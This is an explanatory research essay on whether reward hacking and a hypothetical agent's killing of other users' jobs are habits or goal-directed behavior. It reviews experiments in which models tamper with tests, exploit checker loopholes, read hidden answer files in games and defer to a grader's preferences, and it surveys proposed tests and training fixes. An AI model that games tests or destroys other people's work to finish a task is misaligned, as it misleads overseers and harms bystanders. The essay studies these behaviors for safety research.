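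These results are hard to explain if breaking promises was a habit triggered by blocked tasks. A habit should have survived the change of belief, and on a simple view of overtraining, more training should have made it more persistent. Instead, the share of promises broken when the grader wanted honesty fell from 24% to 9%.

Results on coding style support the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues tested four o3 checkpoints on 14 coding tests involving harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over the tests, the grader's advantage over users, leadership and an invented European law grew between the first checkpoint and the last. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less. The pattern was uneven, though, and the grader's advantage over users probably shrank in one test that mixed coding with moral dilemmas.

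The late checkpoint may simply have been better at recalling the documents. It mentioned them more often, even when the researchers compared responses of similar length. When they counted only responses that recalled the documents correctly, the overall increase remained. But that filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of ten tests, so the comparison uses little data. The evidence also comes from one training run, and these checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

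The method measures whether the model follows the grader's wishes, but not whether doing so still benefits the model. During the test, the model's choices did not affect its weights. The late checkpoint's promise-breaking was flexible, but its deference to the grader may itself have been left over from training, when the grader's approval did affect the weights.

### Does training a model to hack make it seek reward?

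A model could learn a narrow trick, such as always disabling difficult tests, without learning to pursue graders' approval in general. To find out whether reward hacking comes with this broader pursuit, Højmark and colleagues used two models, gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained both on coding tasks in which tampering with the tests earned reward, and both had learned to do it.

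The researchers then gave the two hackers and their original versions the documents about coding style. In one set of short programming tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacker. In Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. These figures are for the choice between two ways of building a list in Python, but the gap also rose for the other two style choices.

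The documents never mentioned tampering, and a habit of tampering wouldn't by itself make a model respond to the grader's style preferences. Training on hacks must therefore have taught gpt-oss-120b something more general. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less. However, the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company.

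These results don't show that the hacking itself depended on beliefs about the grader. The researchers changed the models' beliefs about coding style and measured coding style. They also checked that the hackers still hacked afterwards, using tasks that included an impossible test. The gpt-oss-120b hacker got that test to pass in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original model after the same document training. The Kimi hacker edited the test file in 13% of runs, while the original version never did.

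No document had said that the grader objected to tampering, so a model that hacked purely to please the grader would have had no reason to stop. This persistence therefore should not be read as habit. By then, the gpt-oss-120b hacker also rarely edited the test file (2% of runs), although it had learned that kind of tampering from Redwood. It mostly wrote programs that special-cased the impossible test. This could be a new means to the same end, or the document training could have weakened one learned trick more than another.

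### When the belief changes and the behavior doesn't

Suppose a model keeps tampering after it learns that its grader now penalizes tampering. We would expect this if the tampering were a habit, but there are several other explanations.

- The model may know the fact when asked and fail to recall it while working. On the promise test, only about 1% of Kimi's responses mentioned the documents about error handling, and its error handling hardly changed.
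- It may want the tests to pass for their own sake, or want to finish the task, whatever the grader thinks.
- It may be following someone else. When the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 9% of runs, it was doing what the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted.

As in the devaluation test, a large shift is therefore much more informative than no shift. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to affect behavior reliably, and they warn that a null result with a new model could mean that the documents hadn't worked. If a model hacks 80% of the time under one belief and 30% under the other, beliefs about the grader account for the 50-point difference. The remaining 30% might be habit, but the experiment can't show that it is.

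### Changing the reward during training

Another way to distinguish the two views is to change what the grader rewards. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on programming problems. The checker had three known loopholes, each of which let a wrong program pass. The researchers used a complete set of tests to identify hacks. Sustained hacking, which they defined as at least 25% of solutions in two consecutive evaluations, began around training step 164.

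At about step 180, when 40% of solutions were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy under a different reward. They didn't tell the copies about the change.

| Reward after the switch | Result |
|---|---|
| Two loopholes closed, one still open | After 60 steps, 49% to 61% of solutions used the open loophole, depending on which it was |
| Honest scoring with the complete tests | Hacking fell from 40% to 6% in 20 steps, and then to 3% |
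| Honest scoring for 80 steps, then the original flawed checker | Hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time |
| Random numbers | 4% to 7% of solutions looked like hacks |

Where one loophole remained, it accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. The weights were still changing, so training could have adapted the model's behavior even if the model could not adapt by itself. The result therefore does not show that the model was pursuing a high score and changed its method when the old one failed.

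A model could shift toward the exploit that still earns reward without having any belief about the grader. Suppose a policy stores only the probability of each action, and each training step multiplies the odds of the rewarded action by 1.1. It uses three exploits 13% of the time each, and then two of them stop earning reward. After 25 steps, the odds of using the third have grown by a factor of $1.1^{25}$, or about 10.8, which raises its share from 13% to 62% of solutions.

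By the same calculation, hacking returns quickly, rising from 3% to 25% of attempts in 25 steps. If the policy had started at one hack in a million attempts, it would have needed about 133 steps to reach 25%. Honest scoring had made hacking rare in the real model, but still far more common than it may have been before the model discovered the loopholes.

Beigi and colleagues' data suggest that hacking did not return unusually fast for a model at that stage. Among checkpoints from before hacking first took hold, some hacked less than 5% of the time but already scored high on questions about exploits, and 20 steps later these hacked 37% of the time on average. The retrained model mostly skipped the long early period in which the original had yet to learn how to hack. The result is still worrying for anyone who hopes to remove hacking with a short period of honest training, and it resembles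 the quick relapse of animals when an old response is rewarded again.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed a similar pattern in two much smaller models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, that were allowed to rewrite their own tests. The models tried this from the start, but their programs still failed the tests they wrote. After about ten steps they turned to honest solving, and after about 25 they went back to rewriting tests and succeeded. Their return to hacking depended on how often honest solving earned reward. On easier problems, the larger model never went back to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update, both models went back sooner. Here too, training is enough to explain the change, since honest solving can't become more common if it rarely earns reward.

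### What is inside the model?

Beigi and colleagues questioned the model at fixed points in training to find out what it had learned. They showed it programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited checker would accept it, and how it might pass despite being wrong. Two other language models graded the answers. The overall score was the share of a fixed set of hacks for which all three answers were good.

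The score for the model's explanations of how to hack began rising about 40 steps before sustained hacking started. After the switch to honest scoring, hacking fell to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73, so the model could still explain how to hack. When two loopholes closed, the model's explanations of the remaining one also improved 12 to 17 steps before it began to use that loophole more.

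Each checkpoint's weights are fixed while it answers, so the answers are evidence about the model as well as the training procedure. But even if a model can explain an exploit, that understanding may not be why it uses it. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored higher on the questions than the Qwen model (0.82 compared with 0.78) but hacked less (48% of solutions compared with 65%). The questions also prompt the model to look for loopholes, which it might not do while writing a program.

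Stronger evidence comes from changing the model's internal activity. The researchers found activity patterns associated with good answers to the three questions and removed them while the model worked. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, a larger drop than when they removed random patterns or ones associated with successful coding. The model's ability to write correct programs hardly changed, falling from 61% to 59%. So the trained model, with its weights fixed, was using something related to the checker when it hacked.

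The intervention also reduced the number of partly correct programs that passed the checker and increased the number of ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues therefore describe the patterns as involved in producing what the checker will accept, whether legitimately or not. This is evidence against a very simple habit, in which a programming problem triggers a memorized exploit. It doesn't show that the model, with its weights frozen, would change exploits if told that a loophole had closed. A frozen model could rely on a learned estimate of which programs pass, and that estimate could be as out of date as any other stored value.

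Wu and Tang searched their small models' internal activity for three concepts: taking a shortcut, deceiving someone, and being aware of evaluation. They found the pattern for each by comparing pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in that concept. The shortcut pattern rose with hacking during training and separated hacks from other attempts almost perfectly. The evaluation pattern followed hacking much less closely. Wu and Tang conclude that these models represented hacking mainly as an opportunistic shortcut, not as a strategy aimed at an evaluator.

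This is some evidence against reward-seeking in small models, but it is only a correlation, and a model can know that someone will check its work without knowing what they want. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored just 0.10 on the questions about exploits and hacked 8% of the time. A model that small may not be able to represent a grader well enough to pursue its approval, so findings about it may not carry over to larger systems such as o3.

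### Hacking again in the same conversation

Testing frozen models in games avoids the problem of continued training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play text games and planted opportunities to cheat in a simulated file system the models could access. A program recorded each time a model used one of these opportunities.

In the experiment on repetition, three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played Wordle, in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. The answer was in a hidden file. Each model played 20 runs of ten games, with a record of the run's earlier games in its context. The models often needed several games to find the file, but once a model had read it, it almost always read it again in later games.

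Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" and take its repetition as a sign that it is deliberate. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but a habit would also produce repetition. A simpler explanation is that the model has already found the file after the first hack, so later hacks take less effort. The comparison also mixes different models and runs. Those that had already hacked may have been more prone to hacking from the start, in which case a first hack would predict a second without causing it.

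Whatever the explanation, the weights stayed the same throughout. The particular choice that the model repeated came from its context, as in the game with two planets.

The same study contains better evidence that frozen models hack for a reason. Five models played Wordle and two other puzzles at five levels of difficulty, and in most cases they hacked more as the puzzles got harder. In Wordle, the researchers raised the difficulty by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, so longer games can't explain the increase. The easy games resemble the free-memory variant of the job-killing example, because a player with plenty of guesses has less need to cheat. If the sight of the file system alone triggered the hacking, it should have been about as common in easy games as in hard ones. The evidence is limited, because each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, and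 a low number of guesses could have become a cue for cheating.

The models' hacking varied with need, which suggests that they were trying to win, and a model can do that without caring about a grader. In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed a bug that would have revealed letters of the answer, decided that using it was against the rules, and went on looking for where the game stored the secret word.

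## How could a habit be identified in a trained model, and can it be trained away?

If the job-killing agent keeps killing jobs after the user cancels the task, habit is only one possible cause. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that inferring the cause from behavior alone is just as hard in people. Researchers can gather more evidence about a trained model than about a person, because they can copy the model exactly, train the copies differently and switch off parts of the network.

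Schulz and Scheuber have designed a devaluation experiment that uses these advantages, but they have not run it. Nobody else appears to have published results from it.

### A devaluation experiment for machines

Schulz and Scheuber designed their three-stage experiment to help explain the compulsive behavior of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They want to know whether strong habits or weak goal-directed control would produce such behavior in a machine.

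1. *Training.* An agent earns rewards by responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length.
2. *Devaluation.* The experimenters either set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless.
3. *Test.* The cues return, and the agent gets no feedback on what it does.

For the job-killing agent, the experimenters could stop training one copy as soon as it kills jobs in nearly every task, and give the other twenty times as much training. They would then devalue the outcome, which is a finished task. They could do this silently, by training both copies on a machine with free memory and no other jobs, where finishing now earns 0, or openly, by putting a cancellation notice in the prompt. Afterward, they would return each copy to the crowded computer, record its first command and end the trial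 before it sees the result, because a language model can learn from a result in its context even if its weights are frozen.

Silent devaluation may not work on a language model if its training method only compares attempts with one another, because when every attempt earns 0, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. The agent might then keep killing jobs because it had not learned that finishing no longer earned reward. To check whether it had, the experimenters would need something like the consumption test for rats. They could offer the agent a choice between finishing a task and doing something that still earns reward, in a setting with no other users' jobs.

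### Training length, knowledge and silencing

Schulz and Scheuber derive three predictions from each explanation. The table applies them to a job-killing agent that has failed the devaluation test.

| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of what killing jobs achieves | After silencing the pathway from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Both copies kill jobs for canceled tasks | Poor | The agent still kills jobs for canceled tasks |
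| Strong habit | Only the copy with long training does | Good | The agent kills jobs only for tasks that still matter |

Training length is the easiest of the three to study. The models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned fit the lower row, since they repeated the old action more often at step 800 than at step 20. But long training can also damage a model's unrelated abilities, so experimenters would have to check that these were intact. Language models are also trained on texts about habits, including some that claim long practice makes habits rigid, and may behave as those texts describe.

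The knowledge test has a similar weakness. Any model trained on computer manuals can correctly answer that killing a process frees memory, whether or not it learned this in the training environment. A fairer test would use an arbitrary fact about that environment, such as which of two meaningless command names freed more memory.

Schulz and Scheuber therefore rely most on silencing, which changes the network but not the prompt. The experimenters would have to find the part of the network that leads from the job list to the kill command and turn it off. If the agent then stopped killing jobs altogether, they would learn little, because they might only have broken its ability to issue the command. It would be evidence of a habit if the agent stopped killing jobs for canceled tasks but still killed them when the task mattered and memory was short.

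Silencing produces that result only if the agent has a goal-directed part that can take over. Without one, the agent would remain insensitive to the cancellation, no matter how habitual its behavior was. Schulz and Scheuber also acknowledge that experimenters can silence the habitual component only if they can tell it apart from the goal-directed one, which is rarely possible in current networks.

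Neither row describes an agent that values killing jobs for its own sake. Such an agent would presumably know what killing achieves and would have other routes to it after the silencing. If an agent has good knowledge of what killing achieves and keeps killing jobs, that is therefore a reason to suspect a live goal, although the experiment was not designed to detect one.

### A fresh conversation and a told copy

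Before looking for a habit in the weights, experimenters need to know that the behavior comes from them. The simplest control is to run the agent in a fresh conversation with no memory files. If it still kills jobs, the behavior must come from the weights.

Schulz (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, though without a devaluation test. He trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, on a game in which only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. He then cleared the prompts, reset the training procedure's running statistics and taught every copy a new game. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers improved faster, even on two sequences of answers where these copies started behind their twins. Training can therefore leave something in the weights that a test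 of the model's current answers doesn't detect.

The other control is a *told copy*, which is the model as it was before training, with the training examples or a description of them in its prompt. For the job-killing agent, experimenters might write in the prompt that in 5,000 earlier tasks, killing other users' jobs led to success and starting immediately led to failure. They would then give the told copy a canceled task.

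If the told copy kills jobs as often as the trained agent does, reading about the history is enough to produce the behavior, and the experiment can't show that training by reward created anything more. If the told copy leaves the jobs alone, training had an effect that the description did not. A small model may be unable to use such a description at all, so this second conclusion holds only if the copy can use one on some other task. Even then, Schulz and Scheuber admit, reading a history and training on it may have different effects. They audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them, and found that none had used a told copy.

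A told copy also can't rule out that training strengthened a character the model already knew from text, such as a ruthless administrator. Experimenters can test this by telling an untrained copy to play the character, or by removing the internal pattern associated with the character from the trained agent. An agent playing a ruthless administrator would probably cause other kinds of trouble too, whereas an agent with a habit tied to the job list would not.

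### Why extinguished behavior comes back

The obvious way to try to remove a habit is to keep training the model without rewarding the action, which psychologists call extinction. But *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which extinction suppressed a response without erasing what the rat had learned.

Renewal is one line of evidence for this. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever in one chamber, then extinguish the pressing in another that looks, smells and feels different. When they put the rat back in the first chamber, it starts pressing again, although pressing still earns nothing. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* compares this to people who stop using a drug during treatment and relapse when they return to places they associate with it.

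A suppressed response can also return after a delay (spontaneous recovery) or after some free food (reinstatement). Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, study another form of relapse, resurgence, in which the old response returns when its replacement is no longer rewarded. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes an example. Diaz and colleagues rewarded rats for pressing the middle lever of seven, then for pulling a chain instead. When they stopped rewarding chain pulls as well, the rats briefly went back to the levers and spread their presses across them much as they had in training. That similarity suggests that the rats were repeating the old behavior rather than trying things at random.

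Bouton (2014) concludes in *Why Behavior Change is Difficult to Sustain* that punishing a behavior or rewarding an alternative also tends to inhibit the original behavior without erasing it.

Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats until they pressed a lever for food pellets out of habit, made some of them dislike the pellets, and extinguished the pressing in a second chamber. Back in the original chamber, the rats pressed again whether or not they disliked the pellets. They also pressed again in a third chamber, but there the rats that disliked the pellets pressed less. So the habit was tied to the place where it had formed, and the rats still knew what pressing was for. Surprise, like a change of place, can make habitual behavior goal-directed again. In another experiment that Bouton describes, an unexpected meal of a different food just before the test had this effect on rats.

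For the job-killing agent, the equivalent of a chamber is anything that distinguishes one computer from another. Retraining on a test server might stop the agent from killing jobs there but not on the machines people use. This is only an analogy, because further training changes the weights that produced the behavior and may not preserve the old response. The return of reward hacking after a period of honest scoring hints that an old response can survive, but training had started to reward the hacking again. To test for renewal, researchers would have to freeze the retrained model and change only its setting.

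### Making the response depend on the task

Liu and colleagues try to prevent the problem by adding a penalty that applies if a recorded response depends less on the task than it did before fine-tuning.

The penalty uses the model's prediction cost for a recorded response, which is the average of $-\log(\text{probability})$ over the response's tokens. A likely response has a low cost. For each example, the researchers calculate the cost once with the original task, $L_{\text{task}}$, and once with a similarly worded but different task in its place, $L_{\text{swap}}$. Everything else in the prompt stays the same. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the ratio and the penalty are

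$$\rho = \frac{L_{\text{swap}}}{L_{\text{task}}}, \qquad \text{penalty} = 0.3\,\max\bigl(0,\ \log \rho_{\text{start}} - \log \rho_{\text{now}}\bigr).$$

Suppose that before fine-tuning, a response has a loss of 2.0 with its own task and 3.0 with the substitute, a ratio of 1.5. Fine-tuning lowers the losses to 0.5 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.2. The training procedure then adds a penalty of about 0.07 to its ordinary loss. If the loss with the substitute were 0.75 or more, the penalty would be zero.

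In this invented example, a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token, and a loss of 0.75 to about 47%. The old response can therefore become much more likely under the wrong task without any penalty, as long as its loss under the right task falls by at least the same proportion.

On kinds of task or product left out of its training, Qwen3-8B had an average success rate of 47.6% with the penalty, compared with 42.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was clearest in the science environment, where success rose from 25.4% to 32.3% and varied by less than a point between training runs. In the household environment it rose from 54.9% to 59.4%, but repeated runs of ordinary fine-tuning differed by about as much. Two other models also improved with the penalty, by an average of 5.5 and 3.3 points.

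The gain depended on which substitute tasks were used. When Liu and colleagues picked them at random, the success rate in the science environment was 24.7%, no better than with ordinary training. They suggest that the recorded response may already be unlikely under an unrelated task, so the model learns little from the comparison.

Another weakness is that the penalty covers the whole response, including the written reasoning before the action. A model could avoid the penalty by making only its reasoning depend on the task, as in the earlier case of the cellphone and the drawer.

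For reinforcement learning, the researchers instead paired some of the responses that had scored below average with a similar task, and trained the model to be less likely to give them there too. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B then repeated an old action that was wrong for its new task.

| Environment | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With substitute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
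| Household | 1.4% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| Science | 0.5% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Shop | 10.0% | 34.8% | 28.4% |

The method reduced the repetition but left it well above its original level in the household tasks and the shop. One reason may be that the method used only poor responses, which would rarely include an action that succeeds at its own task, as killing jobs did.

### Varying the need and charging for the action

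Developers can also change the training tasks so that the action isn't always useful. Some of Bouton's experiments on rats offer indirect support for this. Rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever while a tone sounded. Pressing became a habit if it earned pellets during every tone, but stayed goal-directed if it earned them during only half the tones, even though the researchers matched the amount of rewarded practice. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once they can predict the reward. However, when the signal was a lever sliding into the chamber instead of a tone, habits formed under both arrangements. The rats also couldn't tell in advance which tones would bring pellets, whereas the job-killing agent can read how much memory is free.

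Leaving memory free in half of the job-killing agent's training tasks would achieve little by itself. As calculated earlier, the agent gains $(1-p)c$ by killing only when necessary, and $c$, the reward it loses by killing unnecessarily, is almost zero. Developers would also have to penalize killing. With a penalty of 0.2, an agent that killed jobs only when memory was short would average 0.1 more reward per task than one that always killed them, as long as checking memory didn't reduce its reward. Penalizing kills without varying whether memory was short wouldn't teach the agent when to kill. It would lower the agent's score on every task, or stop the killing altogether if the penalty exceeded the benefit.

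In an experiment, Schulz first trained a model to answer "B, then A", then penalized every copy of it by 0.2 for starting with B. One copy in each pair received a reward nine times in ten for the trained answer and one time in ten for any other. The other copy received the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered.

| | Episodes with "B, then A" | Episodes with "A, then A" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward depended on the answer | 4,039 of 4,096 | 23 of 4,096 |
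| Reward did not depend on the answer | 634 of 4,096 | 2,369 of 4,096 |

The two answers differ only in the move that carried the charge. The copies that still needed the trained answer kept using it despite the charge, while the others mostly switched to the uncharged alternative. Because every copy faced the charge, the experiment doesn't show how much of the change the charge caused. The weights were also still changing, and each copy faced only one of the two situations, whereas the job-killing agent would have to learn from both and tell them apart.

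A penalty works only on actions that the developers can detect. If they penalize the kill command, the agent may learn to free memory in another way that does just as much damage. A penalty high enough to prevent every unnecessary kill may also prevent necessary ones, although developers may accept that when the jobs belong to other people.

Varying one reason for the action also may not teach the agent about the others. It could learn to leave jobs alone whenever the memory reading is high but still kill them when a task is canceled. Developers could add canceled tasks and fixed memory shares to the training, but the agent might learn a separate cue for each. They could check for this by training it on two of the three variants and testing it on the third.

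## Does a behavior that has lost its purpose still count as instrumental?

Suppose the job-killing agent keeps killing other users' jobs after the user cancels the task. Whether the killing is still a means to an end depends partly on whether a means needs a current end or only one that existed when the agent learned the behavior. Psychologists and philosophers have defended at least five positions that bear on this. Some differ only in how they use words such as "purpose" and "function", while others lead to different predictions about what the agent will do next.

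### A present belief and a present desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a strict standard for explaining an animal's action by its purpose. It requires experimental evidence that the action comes from a desire for some outcome, rationally combined with a belief that the action brings that outcome about. Devaluation experiments test for the desire, and contingency degradation tests for the belief. By this standard, an agent that no longer wants to finish a canceled task cannot be killing jobs in order to finish it.

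In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend the standard with the case of a pigeon that pecks at a small visual signal because the signal has always come before food. The experimenters then withhold food whenever the pigeon pecks. After enough trials without food, the pigeon stops pecking, the food returns, and the pigeon starts pecking again. One bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

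The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position may still believe that approaching the food works, because it gets food some of the time (about 30% in a study of chicks). Heyes and Dickinson answer that the pecking comes back after trials in which *not* pecking brought food. An animal acting on the belief that pecking produces food would have no reason to start again after those trials.

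Allen and Bekoff object more broadly that no experiment can test a belief in isolation. If the animal fails to adjust, the experimenters may have changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson agree, but defend their standard as practical. They argue that people see purposes so readily, even in a sunflower turning toward the light, that explaining an action by its purpose means little unless some result could count against the explanation. They add that evolution makes an animal's behavior look rational in its usual surroundings whatever produces it, so only unusual conditions can reveal what produces it. Training likewise makes an AI agent's behavior look rational on its training tasks.

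Another objection is that an action might have a purpose without resting on a belief and a desire. Butterfill argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that no single model fits every case, so there must be at least two kinds of purposive action. If so, the job-killing agent could fail the belief-and-desire test and still be acting for a purpose. But this view faces a question that Heyes and Dickinson put to Allen and Bekoff, which is how anyone could tell such an action from one with no purpose.

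### A purpose that comes from history

Philosophers of biology use the idea of purpose differently, to explain why a heart is for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise, although it does both. In his 1973 article "Functions", Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits the article with reorienting the whole debate and treats much of the later literature as refining Wright's idea.

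Ruth Millikan's version, the "proper function", depends on an item's history rather than on what the item can do at present. Her main argument is that accounts without history can't deal with items that are unable to perform their functions. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, but an account based only on its present abilities would give it no such function. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, which surveys the two approaches, describes a near-universal consensus among philosophers that accounts based on present abilities have no room for dysfunction.

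Several defenders of the historical view extend it from evolution to learning by trial and error, where success makes a behavior more frequent. Reinforcement learning works this way. Killing jobs became common because it freed memory and let the agent finish, so on this view that is still its purpose, even on a machine with 200 gigabytes free. If the computer gives each user a fixed share of memory, killing jobs can no longer achieve its purpose, like the damaged heart.

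The training history alone does not seem to settle what function killing serves, because every kill in training freed memory, let the agent finish and led to a reward. After a cancellation, killing still serves its function if that function is to free memory, but not if it is to finish tasks that somebody wants.

Critics also point to doubles, which are items with the same structure but different histories. Two agents, for example, could have identical weights even though one learned to kill jobs because doing so freed memory, while the other trained on a machine where killing jobs freed nothing but a faulty scoring program rewarded it. The two agents would behave identically in every possible test, yet killing jobs would have the purpose of freeing memory only in the first.

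In *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, Mitchell defends the historical view against this objection. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter offer a rival theory that defines a trait's function by what the trait is disposed to do from now on. Mitchell argues that their theory doesn't address why the trait exists, which is the problem historical theories were meant to solve. The two agents do differ in why they have the behavior, even if no experiment on them could reveal it.

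### How recent must the selection be?

Some cave-dwelling fish have remnants of eyes that cannot see. Their ancestors' eyes evolved for seeing, but it would be odd to say the remnants are still for seeing. Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a trait's functions are the effects that explain why natural selection has kept it in the *recent* past. A trait can therefore lose its function but remain in place as a vestige. On this view, killing jobs was instrumental in training but may no longer be.

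"Recent" is hard to apply to frozen weights. If we measure recency in training steps, the latest selection is always the last step before the freeze, so killing jobs keeps its function for as long as anyone runs the agent. If we measure it in time in use, killing jobs eventually loses its function, but so do all the agent's other behaviors, including the ones users rely on, because no update has favored any of them since the freeze.

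Schwartz's *Proper Function and Recent Selection* raises the corresponding objection about living things. A trait may persist because there is no variation for selection to work on, or because selection favored it for some other effect. In either case, the trait could plainly still have its function without having been recently selected for it.

Both situations could arise with trained agents. Suppose a training method compares eight attempts at the same task, and the agent spares other users' jobs in only one attempt in a thousand. The chance that a group of eight contains such an attempt is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of groups, all eight attempts kill jobs, so the comparison can't favor killing over sparing. Selection for killing has nearly stopped, although training continues. As for other effects, a company may keep an agent in service because it finishes its work.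 That choice preserves all the agent's weights, and with them the tendency to kill jobs, regardless of what killing them does.

Schwartz proposes a "Continuing Usefulness" account, which requires that a trait has remained useful instead of requiring recent selection. This seems to suit frozen models better. Behaviors that still help users would keep their functions, and killing jobs would lose its function on a machine that never runs short of memory. The account would still need a rule for how long a behavior must be useless before it loses its function.

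### What if the agent's actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as "systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world" in some other way. A rock of the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenters swap the cheese's two probabilities and the mouse knows it, the mouse will choose left. It will also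 choose left if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

The formal definition starts from a diagram of causes and effects. Each variable $V$ in the diagram has a *mechanism*, $\tilde V$, which sets how $V$ depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the chance of sliding, and the mechanism of the mouse's choice $D$ is its decision rule, $\tilde D$. Experimenters draw a link from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde D$ if changing $\tilde W$ while holding every other mechanism fixed changes the decision rule. The link is *terminal* if it meets two conditions.

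1. The decision rule can still respond to $\tilde W$ after the experimenters cut every variable that $W$ directly affects off from its causes.
2. The decision rule never responds to $\tilde W$ after they cut every variable that $D$ directly affects off from its causes.

A terminal link marks $W$ as something the agent values for its own sake and $D$ as one of its decisions. The mouse values getting the cheese for its own sake, since nothing further depends on it and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is. The mouse's position is only a means, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. Free memory is likewise a means for the job-killing agent if the agent would stop caring how killing jobs affects memory once finishing no longer depended on memory.

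Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues write, a learned policy is generally not an agent, because after training it won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. The training process is an agent, since training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They compare this to a thermostat. If the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. By analogy, killing jobs was a means for the training process but is not one for the frozen policy it produced.

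Their analysis of actor–critic training, which produced the CoinRun agent, helps explain what the freeze removes. They model the critic as an agent that tries to predict reward correctly and the actor as one that follows the critic's advice. Only the critic responds directly to how actions change the world, and the actor adapts through the critic. After training, CoinRun's actor could no longer learn from the critic that the coin had moved.

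*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and their procedure finds an agent in one version and none in the other. Kenton and colleagues do offer a way to tell the two kinds of variable apart by how long a change lasts. If the mouse plays many times, a change to a mechanism lasts through all the games, so the mouse can learn from it, while a change to an ordinary variable affects one game after the learning is over. They also accept that their results depend on which variables the researcher includes. If a diagram of the job-killing agent left out whether the task was finished, the procedure could label free memory as something the agent valued for its own sake.

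A language model with frozen weights raises the same problem, because it can still act differently after reading a cancellation notice. A researcher can treat the notice as one more input to a fixed policy, in which case the model hasn't adapted, or as a change in the world to which the model has adapted.

### What if the outcome were already assured?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, take the second view of language models and ask what an agent intends. In their simplest definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that action were certain to lead to the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure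 to get it anyway. But he would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

The full definition compares the policy the agent follows, $\pi$, with an alternative, $\hat\pi$. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set $Y$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum U\Bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Bigl[\sum U_{\,Y_{\pi|W}}\Bigr].$$

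The left side is the total utility, or value to the agent, that the agent expects from $\pi$. The right side is the total utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$ turned out as they would have under $\pi$. The set $W$ lists the circumstances in which those outcomes are guaranteed, and it must include the agent's actual circumstances. No smaller $Y$ or $W$ may satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects and lucky accidents.

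In the earlier example of the job-killing agent, killing the jobs and then running the task is worth 0.9 in training, and starting immediately is worth 0. If memory were certain to be free, starting immediately would be worth 1, which is at least as much as killing the jobs first, so the agent intends to free memory. If the other users' work were certain to be lost anyway, starting immediately would still be worth 0, so destroying that work is a side effect, no matter how predictable it is.

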